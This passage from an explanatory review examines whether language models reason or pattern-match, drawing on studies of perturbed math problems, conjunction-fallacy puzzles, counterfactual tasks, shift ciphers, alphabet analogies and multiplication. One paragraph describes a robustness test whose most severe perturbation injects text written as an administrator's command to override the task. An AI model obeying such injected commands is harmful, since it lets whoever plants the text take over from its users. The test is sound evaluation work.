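The kiwi problem, which uses 44 and 58, has a load of 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4, and an extra digit on either number would add 1. A higher load predicted more errors in four of the eight language models with a significant drop. When the researchers added load to their statistical model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight.

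Arithmetic errors can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If each problem takes four calculations, about 96% of the GSM8K solutions and 93% of the variant solutions would have no arithmetic errors. That difference accounts for about 2 points of the model's 8-point drop. On problems with two added clauses, 97.1% of the calculations were correct. Even if each of these problems took six calculations, about 84% of the solutions would have no arithmetic errors, but the model scored 41.8%. Most of its mistakes on these problems must have been in choosing which calculations to do.

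To look for other causes, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models worked examples in four new formats. Two were in ordinary language, one of them with separate headings for the given quantities, the target and the solution. In the other two, the examples were Python functions, so the model wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic. The models responded differently:

- **Phi-2** kept its drop with both ordinary-language formats and lost it with code, which points to weak arithmetic.
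- **Gemma-2B** kept its drop when the examples were merely reworded but lost it when it had to list the quantities under headings. It may have trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which thing.
- **Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B** showed a drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers affected them little or not at all. The researchers could find no explanation for these two except patterns learned in training.
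- **Llama3-8B** often returned nothing when the ordinary-language format was new to it, as though the format and the problem together were too much.

These diagnoses are hypotheses, which the researchers recommend checking with activation patching. They depend on which drops in accuracy were significant under which format, and a small change in a drop can move it across the threshold for significance. A model may also do better with code just because it saw a lot of code in training. Still, the same drop in accuracy probably has different causes in different models, and pattern matching is the leading explanation for only two of the 20.

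### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models lose little accuracy when names and numbers change. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and variant problems, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. It got only the original right in 18 pairs and only the variant right in 5. That imbalance would be unlikely if the pairs were independent, but they reuse the same 100 templates, so a few awkward templates could be responsible. When the model wrote Python code, accuracy still fell, from 97.2% to 95.5%, so arithmetic slips are unlikely to explain this model's remaining drop.

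Added clauses are also less of an obstacle for newer models. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested newer open models on the same sets. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% on the ordinary variants and 87.9% with two added clauses, whereas Gemma2-9B, a model of similar size from 2024, scored 41.8% with two. Training for reasoning seems to account for part of the improvement. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini fell from 86.5% to 63.5%, while a version with further reasoning training fell only from 91.5% to 85.3%. However, Apple published these questions in 2024, so newer models may have trained on them, which could inflate their scores on the variants as well.

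Kirtane and colleagues also reworded 130 harder, high-school-level problems while keeping the numbers fixed. GPT-5 went from 97.7% to 96.9%, which amounts to one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not decline. Some very small models lost around 10 points. (Competition problems with changes that require a new method are a more demanding test.)

The broadest recent test of Apple's 100 problems appeared in August 2026. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used a language model to alter each original in seven ways and at up to five levels of severity, and kept the 4,473 results that passed automatic checks. Six of the seven kinds of change leave the right answer alone. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so that the model ought to say so. Golsefid's *stability* score is accuracy with more weight on the more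 heavily altered questions. The table gives it as a percentage for four kinds of change, with plain accuracy in the top row:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
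| Unanswerable question | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, coped well with rewording, misspellings, odd formatting and irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by about 20 points when irrelevant sentences were added, so smaller models could still be distracted by details like those in the kiwi problem. None of the four models tested is a leading model of 2026, so the results probably understate how well the best current systems would do. But the results may also overstate robustness, because all the answer-preserving changes keep the original numbers, and a model that had memorized the 100 public answers would look robust.

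Conflicting instructions lowered every model's accuracy. Golsefid defines a *collapse point* as the lowest severity level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's normal score. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 2, where the added text only hints at a wrong operation. The two stronger models did not collapse until level 5, where the added text is written as an administrator's command to override the task. A model that obeys such a command fails to decide correctly whose instructions to follow, which is different from using a shortcut in arithmetic. The hints at low severity levels are closer to a surface cue.

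The models recognized 92–95% of the unanswerable questions that lacked essential information. When a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7–8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic. They seem to be following a template, doing the usual calculation for a familiar form of problem without checking that the situation makes sense. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but the models still objected to missing information under the same prompt. A model can also notice a missing number just by trying to calculate, whereas an impossible premise doesn't block the calculation. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, recognized 47% of the impossible premises. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the four models tested, which may have affected these figures.

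## Changing single words in logic and probability puzzles

Rewriting an arithmetic problem often makes it slightly harder or easier, which complicates the comparison. Logic puzzles allow cleaner tests, because whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on the nouns. A model has a *token bias* if its answer changes when a logically irrelevant word changes. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) exclude random mistakes by adding that someone who knows which word changed must be able to predict whether the model will do better or worse.

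### The Linda problem

Most of their tests use the *conjunction fallacy*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. Their best-known puzzle describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. It then asks which of these is more probable:

- (a) Linda works as a bank teller.
- (b) Linda works as a bank teller and is also an active feminist.

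People tend to choose (b), which can't be right. Suppose 1,000 women fit Linda's description and 20 of them are bank tellers. However many of the 20 are active feminists, there can't be more than 20. In general,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

because $P(B \mid A)$, the probability of B given A, is at most 1.

The heuristic of picking the option that best fits the description favours (b). A model that answers (a) may be applying the probability rule, or it may have learned from many copies of the puzzle in its training data to answer (a) when the woman's name is Linda.

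### Testing matched pairs

To separate these possibilities, Jiang and colleagues gave models pairs of puzzles that differed only in supposedly irrelevant words. Their null hypothesis is that the model is a genuine reasoner. Such a model may still slip, but it should slip equally often on both versions. Here are invented results for 100 pairs:

| | Altered puzzle right | Altered puzzle wrong |
|---|---|---|
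| **Original right** | 60 | 18 |
| **Original wrong** | 6 | 16 |

In 76 pairs, the change made no difference. If the word is irrelevant to the model, the other 24 pairs should split roughly evenly, like 24 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

$$z = \frac{n_{21} - n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_{21} + n_{12}}} = \frac{6 - 18}{\sqrt{24}} \approx -2.4$$

$n_{12}$ counts the pairs in which the model solved only the original puzzle, and $n_{21}$ counts the pairs in which it solved only the altered one. A fair coin would produce a split at least this lopsided in the predicted direction about 1% of the time, so the researchers would reject the null hypothesis. They used a 5% threshold and corrected for the number of tests.

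The researchers generated new puzzles, partly with GPT-4's help, so that the models could not have memorized them. The nine models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large and several Llama versions, all now superseded. Most tests used six prompt styles: zero, one or three worked examples, each with and without an instruction to think step by step.

### Which words mattered

The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the paired counts. The prompts included worked examples only in the Linda row and an instruction to think step by step only in the last row. The final column gives the number of significant results across all models and prompt styles.

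| Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra detail in option (b) no longer fits the story | +88.8 | +56.0 | +95.0 | 51 of 54 |
| Worked example about Linda becomes one about Bob | +0.8 | −16.8 | −53.6 | 16 of 18 |
| Celebrity becomes an unknown person (Taylor Swift → Lauren) | +16.0 | +18.0 | +19.0 | 19 of 54 |
| "All roses" becomes "roses", and "some" becomes "a subset of" | −11.0 | −15.5 | −24.0 | 23 of 54 |
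| Premises credited to respected sources such as Bloomberg and MIT | −30.5 | +4.5 | −3.0 | 36 of 54 |
| Prompt names the fallacy | +31.8 | +49.6 | +66.6 | 36 of 36 |

The first row is the best evidence of a heuristic. One puzzle describes a man devoted to his cultural heritage and asks whether he more likely (a) works in law enforcement or (b) works in law enforcement and takes part in cultural preservation. Replacing cultural preservation with ukulele lessons does not change the logic, but it makes (b) fit the description poorly, so the heuristic and the probability rule both favor (a). GPT-4o got at least 360 of the 400 original puzzles wrong and nearly all of those right after the change. When GPT-4o was told to think step by step, the gap was still 70 points. When the prompt contained three worked examples, its results differed on only one pair of puzzles. It could evidently solve such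 puzzles after seeing examples, although it rarely did so without help.

The Linda row is weaker evidence, though it has attracted more attention. The example about Bob changes much more than the name. Bob has a different biography, and his job at a renewable energy company fits his love of nature, whereas bank work hardly fits Linda. His example also reverses the order of the options, so the right answer comes second. According to the paper's appendix, the right answer comes first in four of the five kinds of test puzzle. A model that partly copied the position of the example's answer would therefore do worse after reading about Bob, regardless of his name.

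Jiang and colleagues write that they rejected every null hypothesis for celebrity names, but their results show 19 rejections in 54 tests. Of these, 13 come from the 18 tests without worked examples, so a single example was usually enough to remove any clear effect. For the synonyms of "all" and "some", they name one model as an exception, but three of the nine showed no significant drop under any prompt. One of the three, Claude 3 Sonnet, did better with the less familiar wording, by 20 pairs to 1 when it reasoned step by step. That result didn't count as significant because they tested only for a drop.

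Naming respected sources lowered accuracy significantly in 16 tests and raised it in 20. GPT-4o became more likely to accept an invalid argument when Bloomberg and MIT vouched for its premises, while Claude 3 Sonnet and the smallest Llama model became less likely to. The names clearly influenced these models, but the models did not share a tendency to trust authority.

Naming the fallacy is a different kind of change, since it gives the model useful information. A hint would also help a student who can reason, so a model's improvement after a hint doesn't show that it can't reason.

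### What a rejected hypothesis means

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models are "not yet genuine reasoners". However, their null hypothesis requires a model to be equally accurate on both versions, so a reasoner that applies the right rule but makes slightly more mistakes on unfamiliar wording would fail the test if it were given enough puzzles. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs it gets only the original right 500 times and only the altered version right 300 times. Then $z$ is about −7, which is very strong evidence of an effect, but accuracy has fallen by only 2 points.

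Rejecting the hypothesis therefore shows that the word has some influence, and the size of the effect better indicates how much. Changing the quantifiers changed whether GPT-4o was right in 26 of 200 pairs, so the familiar "all" and "some" did not decide whether it was right in the other 174. The tempting detail in option (b) made an 89-point difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, which is much harder to explain as occasional slips by a model that was otherwise following the probability rule.

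A model can also pass the test without reasoning, since one that answers "yes" to everything will never change its answer when a name changes. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, nearly did this. On ordinary questions about whether a conclusion follows, it was right 99.7% of the time when the answer was yes and 3% of the time when it was no. They therefore score each model by the lower of its accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, and only 9 of their 29 models did better.

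### Content effects in people

People would fail a strict invariance test as well. They reason better when the content of a problem supports the right answer, which psychologists call a *content effect*. For example, people often accept this argument:

- All students read.
- Some people who read also write essays.
- Therefore some students write essays.

They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" becomes "are professors". Both versions are invalid because the readers in the second premise may not include any students.

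Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written puzzles to people and to five older language models: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. They first released the study in 2022 as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. On syllogisms like the one above, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Content did not significantly affect accuracy on a simpler task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...".

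The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better on a version with the same logic, in which the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

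In the new experiment, people scored no better than chance overall. The slowest 15% beat chance, but only on realistic rules. All five models also did better with realistic rules, though the advantage was statistically clear in only three. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, and sensitive to content, in both people and models. They cite an earlier finding that even academic mathematicians solved the abstract card task less than half the time, which suggests that failing it does not rule out genuine reasoning.

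This comparison makes token bias weaker evidence that models don't reason, but it doesn't show that models reason as people do. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have copied human mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that expecting believable statements helps a model predict text, since most text is believable. The models' errors on the card task differed somewhat from people's, as models were less likely to choose the two cards named in the rule. The human results concern believable and realistic content, so they give no reason to think that people would make more mistakes when "a subset of" replaces "some".

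Language models' errors may be becoming more like human ones. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests 38 models on 383 problems designed to trigger particular human fallacies. In models that users rated more highly on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, a larger share of the errors matched the predicted fallacy. Because this is a share of errors, a higher-rated model could still make fewer errors overall.

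### Models of 2025 and 2026

In newer models, changing a name usually has little effect on accuracy. Implausible content and unfamiliar stories still cause larger drops, mainly when a model answers without a chain of thought.

Hasan and colleagues tested names directly, with puzzles such as whether Savir might be at a party if he will probably be there. Their models included Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they turned reasoning off or down wherever they could. In 23 of the 29 models, using names from any of seven national groups instead of the letters X and Y changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points. Replacing "party" with "meeting" or a similar word had a similarly small effect. These puzzles lack a tempting wrong answer, so the results provide little evidence about whether the heuristic behind the Linda problem survives. For that question, Hasan and colleagues cite a 2026 study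 by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, who asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities on conjunction problems and found its judgments coherent.

When Hasan and colleagues replaced "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that...?", Sonnet's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% and Opus's from 78.1% to 20.8%. But "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" can also be a way of asking for agreement, as the researchers point out, and that reading reverses the right answer. Sonnet would then score 82.5% and Opus 79.2%, close to their original results. Both models probably reasoned as well as before but read the new wording as asking for agreement.

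*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 81 logic problems in which implausible nouns replaced the original ones. When the models answered directly, all five did significantly worse than on the original problems, by 11 to 41 percentage points. With a chain of thought, only two did significantly worse: Mistral 7B fell from 87.7% to 61.7% and Llama 3.1 8B from 92.6% to 72.8%. The largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, went from 88.9% to 90.1%.

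Bansal and colleagues also had each model translate the sentences into formal logic and used a theorem prover to draw the conclusions. The strange nouns then made no significant difference, though overall accuracy was lower. This suggests that implausible content interferes more with drawing the conclusion than with reading the premises, but 81 problems are too few to rule out a modest effect on reading.

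*DERELAB* (2026) reports that longer reasoning also reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to handle new information less well when it conflicts with an earlier conclusion. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 showed extreme bias, while extended thinking almost eliminated the bias in Qwen3-32B.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original experiment on recent commercial models. The researchers tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with reasoning on and off. The models solved famous probability paradoxes almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox. When the researchers retold the same problems as new stories, performance fell by more than 20% on average, and the worst results came mostly from models with reasoning off.

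The fall fits the idea that models had learned the famous versions, but it can't be attributed to wording alone. Avena and colleagues rewrote whole stories, which may have made some problems harder to follow, and their set of counterintuitive problems had only 20 items. One disguised problem, a version of the Monty Hall game show puzzle, has the opposite answer to the original because the contestant wants one particular sheep instead of the car. However, some of the stronger models recognized the original problem despite the disguise, so the average may understate how much models rely on familiar puzzles.

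## Unusual rules and improbable answers

A new name or noun leaves the answer to a puzzle unchanged. A harsher test keeps the method but changes one of the rules, so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Take 27 + 62, which is 89 in base ten. In base nine, the digits stop at 8 and a column carries as soon as it reaches nine:

1. 7 + 2 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
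3. The answer is 100.

In base nine, 27 + 62 is 100. Converting to base ten confirms this, since the two numbers are 25 and 56, which add up to 81, or 9 × 9. Someone who knows the column method only has to carry at nine instead of ten. A table of base-ten sums, or a bag of heuristics fitted to them, still gives 89, which can't be right because base nine has no digit 9.

### Counterfactual tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such a variant a *counterfactual task* and wrote variants of 11 familiar tasks. They tested four models of the time, of which GPT-4 was generally the strongest. These are its scores in per cent, with an instruction to think step by step in every row except the one for writing code:

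| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out what Python code prints | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Write Python code | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 78.1 |
| Find a sentence's subject and verb | Object before subject and verb | 76.0 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
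| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locate three objects in a room | Compass turned by 90° | 98.0 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Draw an object with code | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
| Finger guitar chords | Lowest string tuned to D | 42.5 | 25.8 | 100.0 |
| Recall a note of a famous tune | Keys other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
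| Complete a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

To check whether GPT-4 had understood the new rule, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question that depends on it, the *comprehension check*. For base nine, they asked what comes after numbers such as 28 (the answer is 30), and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. In the room task, it had to state the new compass directions in the same answer as the objects' positions. It got the directions right every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 24% of rooms, not much better than the 17% expected from guessing.

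GPT-4 did not manage to apply the swap in the chess variant, where it was right about half the time, as if it were guessing. But it had not ignored the swap either. Half of the openings were legal only in ordinary chess and the other half only in the variant, so a model that kept to the ordinary rules would have got every question about the variant wrong.

Some of the changed tasks may be harder for anyone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-nine sums have slightly more digits on average, and a model that converts to base ten, adds, and converts back can also make mistakes in the conversions. Comparing the unusual bases with one another avoids much of this problem. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 82.3% in base eight and 63.0% in base sixteen, which programmers use, but only 23.4% in base nine and 38.4% in base eleven, which hardly anyone uses. Carrying at eight should be about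 as hard as carrying at nine, so GPT-4 probably did better in base eight because it had seen much more of it in training.

GPT-4's score of 38.6% on base-nine addition is far above chance, since a random guess at a two- or three-digit number is almost never right. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, it reached 88.4%. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand test sums, so the model must already have had most of a workable procedure but did not use it reliably without examples. Some of that procedure could be specific to base nine, because Wu and colleagues chose rules that are uncommon in training text but not absent from it.

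They also point out that accuracy fell more slowly in base ten as the numbers got longer, and they read this as an effect of memorization. Between two and four digits, GPT-4 went from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base nine. This argument is weak, because mistakes compound. A four-digit sum is roughly two two-digit sums side by side, and a model that gets each half right 38.6% of the time gets both right

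$$0.386^2 \approx 14.9\%$$

of the time. Occasional errors in a general procedure would therefore produce the same steep decline in base nine, whether or not GPT-4 had memorized sums in base ten.

Bansal and colleagues later gave the logic task's 81 problems to newer models, most of which showed no significant drop when they used a chain of thought. Wu and colleagues had selected only problems whose premises GPT-4 judged true and whose correct answer matched its judgment of the conclusion. A model could therefore do well on the original versions from general knowledge, without following the argument.

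Bansal and colleagues' results on a broader sample of 204 problems from the same collection suggest that general knowledge helped a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly, scored 86.4% on the 81 originals but 33.3% on the broader sample, the same as guessing among the three possible answers. The broader sample also has longer arguments, which may explain some of the difference. Still, part of the drop on implausible premises probably reflects an inflated starting score.

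### Improbable answers

A familiar rule can produce an unfamiliar answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this should affect how well language models perform, because developers train them mainly to predict the next token of internet text. Their main example is the *shift cipher*, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Each coded message has exactly one solution, so a system that applies the rule should decode common and uncommon messages equally well.

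Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a message given its coded form is

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{message}) \times P(\text{message})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is 1 for the right message and 0 for every other, so the second factor has no effect. A trained network's estimates are rarely exactly 1 or 0. Suppose a model has decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their" and must next decode "bjy". It gives the first factor a value of 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end that sentence. The scores are then 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for "own", so the model picks the wrong word. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake. McCoy and colleagues use the formula to predict which errors a model will make, but don't claim that the model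 computes the two factors separately.

To test the prediction, researchers asked GPT-4 to decode three sets of sentences in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. The first set came from a news site, the second had unlikely words substituted, and the third used the second set's sentences with their words scrambled. In coded form, all three sets were about equally improbable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones.

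They also changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible one, so that people collaborate with "otters" or take on a "beige" responsibility. GPT-4 restored the likely word ("others", "big") more often than it gave the correct one. This is better evidence than the drop in accuracy because it confirms a prediction about which wrong answer GPT-4 would give.

The size of the shift mattered even more than the probability of the message. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the news sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Accuracy was below 3% for every shift except 1, 3 and 13. These three are also the most common in web text. A shift of 1 is the obvious first example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. A model that counted along the alphabet could not do so well at 1 and 3 and fail at 2, so GPT-4 had most likely learned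 a separate set of letter pairs for each common cipher. A table of 26 pairs can decode any message with its own shift, so it counts as an algorithm for that cipher, but it doesn't work for any other shift.

When GPT-4 failed on the rare shifts, it often produced famous text instead. For example, it turned a sentence about a doctor of humanities into the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula predicts this kind of error when the first factor carries almost no information and the second determines the answer.

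McCoy and colleagues found similar effects in other tasks. GPT-4 put words back in order 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was not. It sorted lists of words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. The difficulty of reversing an order probably doesn't explain this second gap, because GPT-4 sorted numbers about as well in descending order (80%) as in ascending order (82%). Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, while it mentions the two numerical orders about equally often.

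All of these results come from direct answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers claim only that some versions of a task are harder for such models, not that the models can't do them. McCoy and others later repeated some of the tests on the reasoning model o1. Written steps should help especially with a cipher, because the model can then work on one letter at a time.

### Three influences on one cipher

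Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model decoded seven-letter words at all 25 shifts. The words ranged from common ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The cipher suits the question because different ways of solving it predict different patterns:

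| If the model... | ...its accuracy should |
|---|---|
| applies the rule exactly | be 100% at every shift |
| applies the rule but sometimes slips | fall as the number of places to count grows |
| remembers common ciphers | peak at a shift of 13 |
| favours probable text | be higher for common words |

The last three patterns appeared together. GPT-4 averaged 32% with a chain of thought, while its accuracy without one was near zero at most shifts. With a chain of thought, accuracy generally fell as the shift grew but rose again between 20 and 25. The rise would make sense if the model sometimes takes the shorter direction around the alphabet, since moving each letter one place forward undoes a shift of 25. A shift of 13 should then be the hardest, yet accuracy peaked there. GPT-4's accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the word.

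That last range overstates the effect on any one step. If errors on the seven letters are independent, a model that gets each letter right 82.5% of the time gets 26% of words right, while 95% accuracy per letter gives 70%. A fairly modest pull towards likely text on each letter is therefore enough to explain the range. The rise and fall with distance is the most interesting of the three patterns, because neither a stored table nor a preference for common words predicts it. It suggests that GPT-4 was following something like the general procedure, with mistakes.

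GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues infer that it could decode every cipher, and that a chain of thought therefore does not produce purely rule-based reasoning. The comparison is not quite fair, because the letter version requires more work that is never written down. Its worked example goes straight from "f" to "s", so the model has to recall where a letter stands, count 13 places and name the letter it lands on without writing out any of these steps. In the number version, it only has to do arithmetic on numbers already in the text. The gap in performance may arise partly because the written chain for letters leaves out the difficult part of each step.

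The researchers conclude that the models combine memorization with a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would object to the word "reasoning". He describes a language model as a function from a limited stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, and he argues that whatever looks like logic in its output is a regularity learned from data, with no guarantee of consistency. The description is correct, but it would also fit a network whose weights carried out column addition without error. Experiments like the cipher study are therefore still necessary to determine which procedure a particular model has learned.

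### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In one kind of analogy problem, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver must change *i j k l* in the same way. The usual answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves forward by one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) used such problems, among others, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* to argue that GPT-3 could solve new kinds of analogy without training on them.

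Because the ordinary alphabet is so familiar, critics replaced it. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used a made-up alphabet and steps of two letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions or replaced the letters with symbols. Suppose the alphabet begins *g p a t m r k d*. If *g p a t* changes to *g p a m*, then *p a t m* should change to *p a t r*. A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet would answer *p a t n*. Both pairs found that GPT models did worse with unfamiliar alphabets, and Lewis and Mitchell regard this as a failure to generalize.

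Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to Hodel and West, and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the models understood the analogies but could not count positions in an unfamiliar order. GPT-4 solved the problems about as well as people when they let it write and run code, which can do the counting. Without code it did significantly worse, as the critics had found.

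This experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the rule. A computer only runs the program it is given, so the model still had to recognize that the last letter moves forward by a certain number of places. The experiment does not explain why GPT-4 needs help to count in a shuffled alphabet but not in the ordinary one. It has probably memorized which letter follows which in the ordinary alphabet, so it doesn't need to count there. If so, its original success depended partly on memory, as the critics suspected.

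Lewis and Mitchell's later study also bears on the counting explanation. They asked the models for the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. The models were generally right, so they can count one place, but a full analogy takes several such look-ups in a row. At 95% accuracy each, five look-ups would all succeed only 77% of the time.

Whether the failure is in analogy or in counting matters less for compositional reasoning, because solving the problem requires both finding a rule and carrying it out. Counting, like the other tasks, also depends on familiarity. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the items in a list, its accuracy depended more on how often the correct number appears in web text than on how large the number was. It could count 30 letters correctly but also answer 30 for a list of 29.

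## Training on compositional tasks and the matching of seen fragments

Outsiders can only estimate how often GPT-4 saw a particular cipher or number base during training. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model themselves on a task with many small steps. They can then test it on problems of a size or structure they left out of training, and check which steps of each problem appeared in the training examples.

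### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, describe each problem by its *computation graph*. Every value that an algorithm calculates is a node, and arrows lead to it from the values used to calculate it. Long multiplication of 7 × 49 goes like this:

1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34.
3. Put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

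The graph has nine nodes: the digits 7, 4 and 9, and the values 63, 3, 6, 28, 34 and 343. Its *reasoning depth* is the number of steps on the longest path to the answer, which is four (9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 343). *Reasoning width* is meant to capture how many values a solver has to keep in parallel. The researchers base it on the most common distance between a node and the nearest input. A simpler measure, *average parallelism*, is the number of nodes divided by the depth, or 9/4 here. All of these numbers depend on the chosen algorithm, and calculating the answer as 7 × 50 − 7 would produce a different graph.

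Some parts of an answer don't require the whole graph. To find them, Dziri and colleagues use *relative information gain*,

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about one digit of the answer and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once some input digits $X$ are known. A value of 1 means that $X$ settles the digit, and 0 means that it doesn't help. For products of two four-digit numbers, the two last digits have a gain of 1 for the last digit of the answer, since 7 × 9 ends in 3 whatever comes before. The two first digits have a gain of 0.79 for the first digit of the answer. But the two last digits have a gain of only 0.10 for the second-last digit, and no pair of input digits appears in the researchers' list as informative about the four digits in the middle.

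A model that relies on surface cues should therefore get the first and last digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong. GPT-4 and its predecessors roughly fit this pattern, often getting the first and last digits right in products that they almost never got completely right.

### Training up to a size limit

Dziri and colleagues used three tasks: multiplication, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two that are next to each other. For example, the best choice from the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 is 3 and 5. Without extra training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right in 2023, and its accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

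The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions of up to four digits by two, with their answers. They also used about 142,000 selection problems and 41,000 puzzles. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did very badly on larger ones. Adding worked solutions to the training examples did not change this.

Small networks sometimes switch from memorizing to applying a general rule long after they have fitted their training data, a change called *grokking*. Dziri and colleagues looked for it in multiplication by training models for up to 60 passes through the data. This cost $50,000 without worked solutions and $40,000 with them. Accuracy on larger problems did not improve, though even longer training might have worked.

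### Matching fragments

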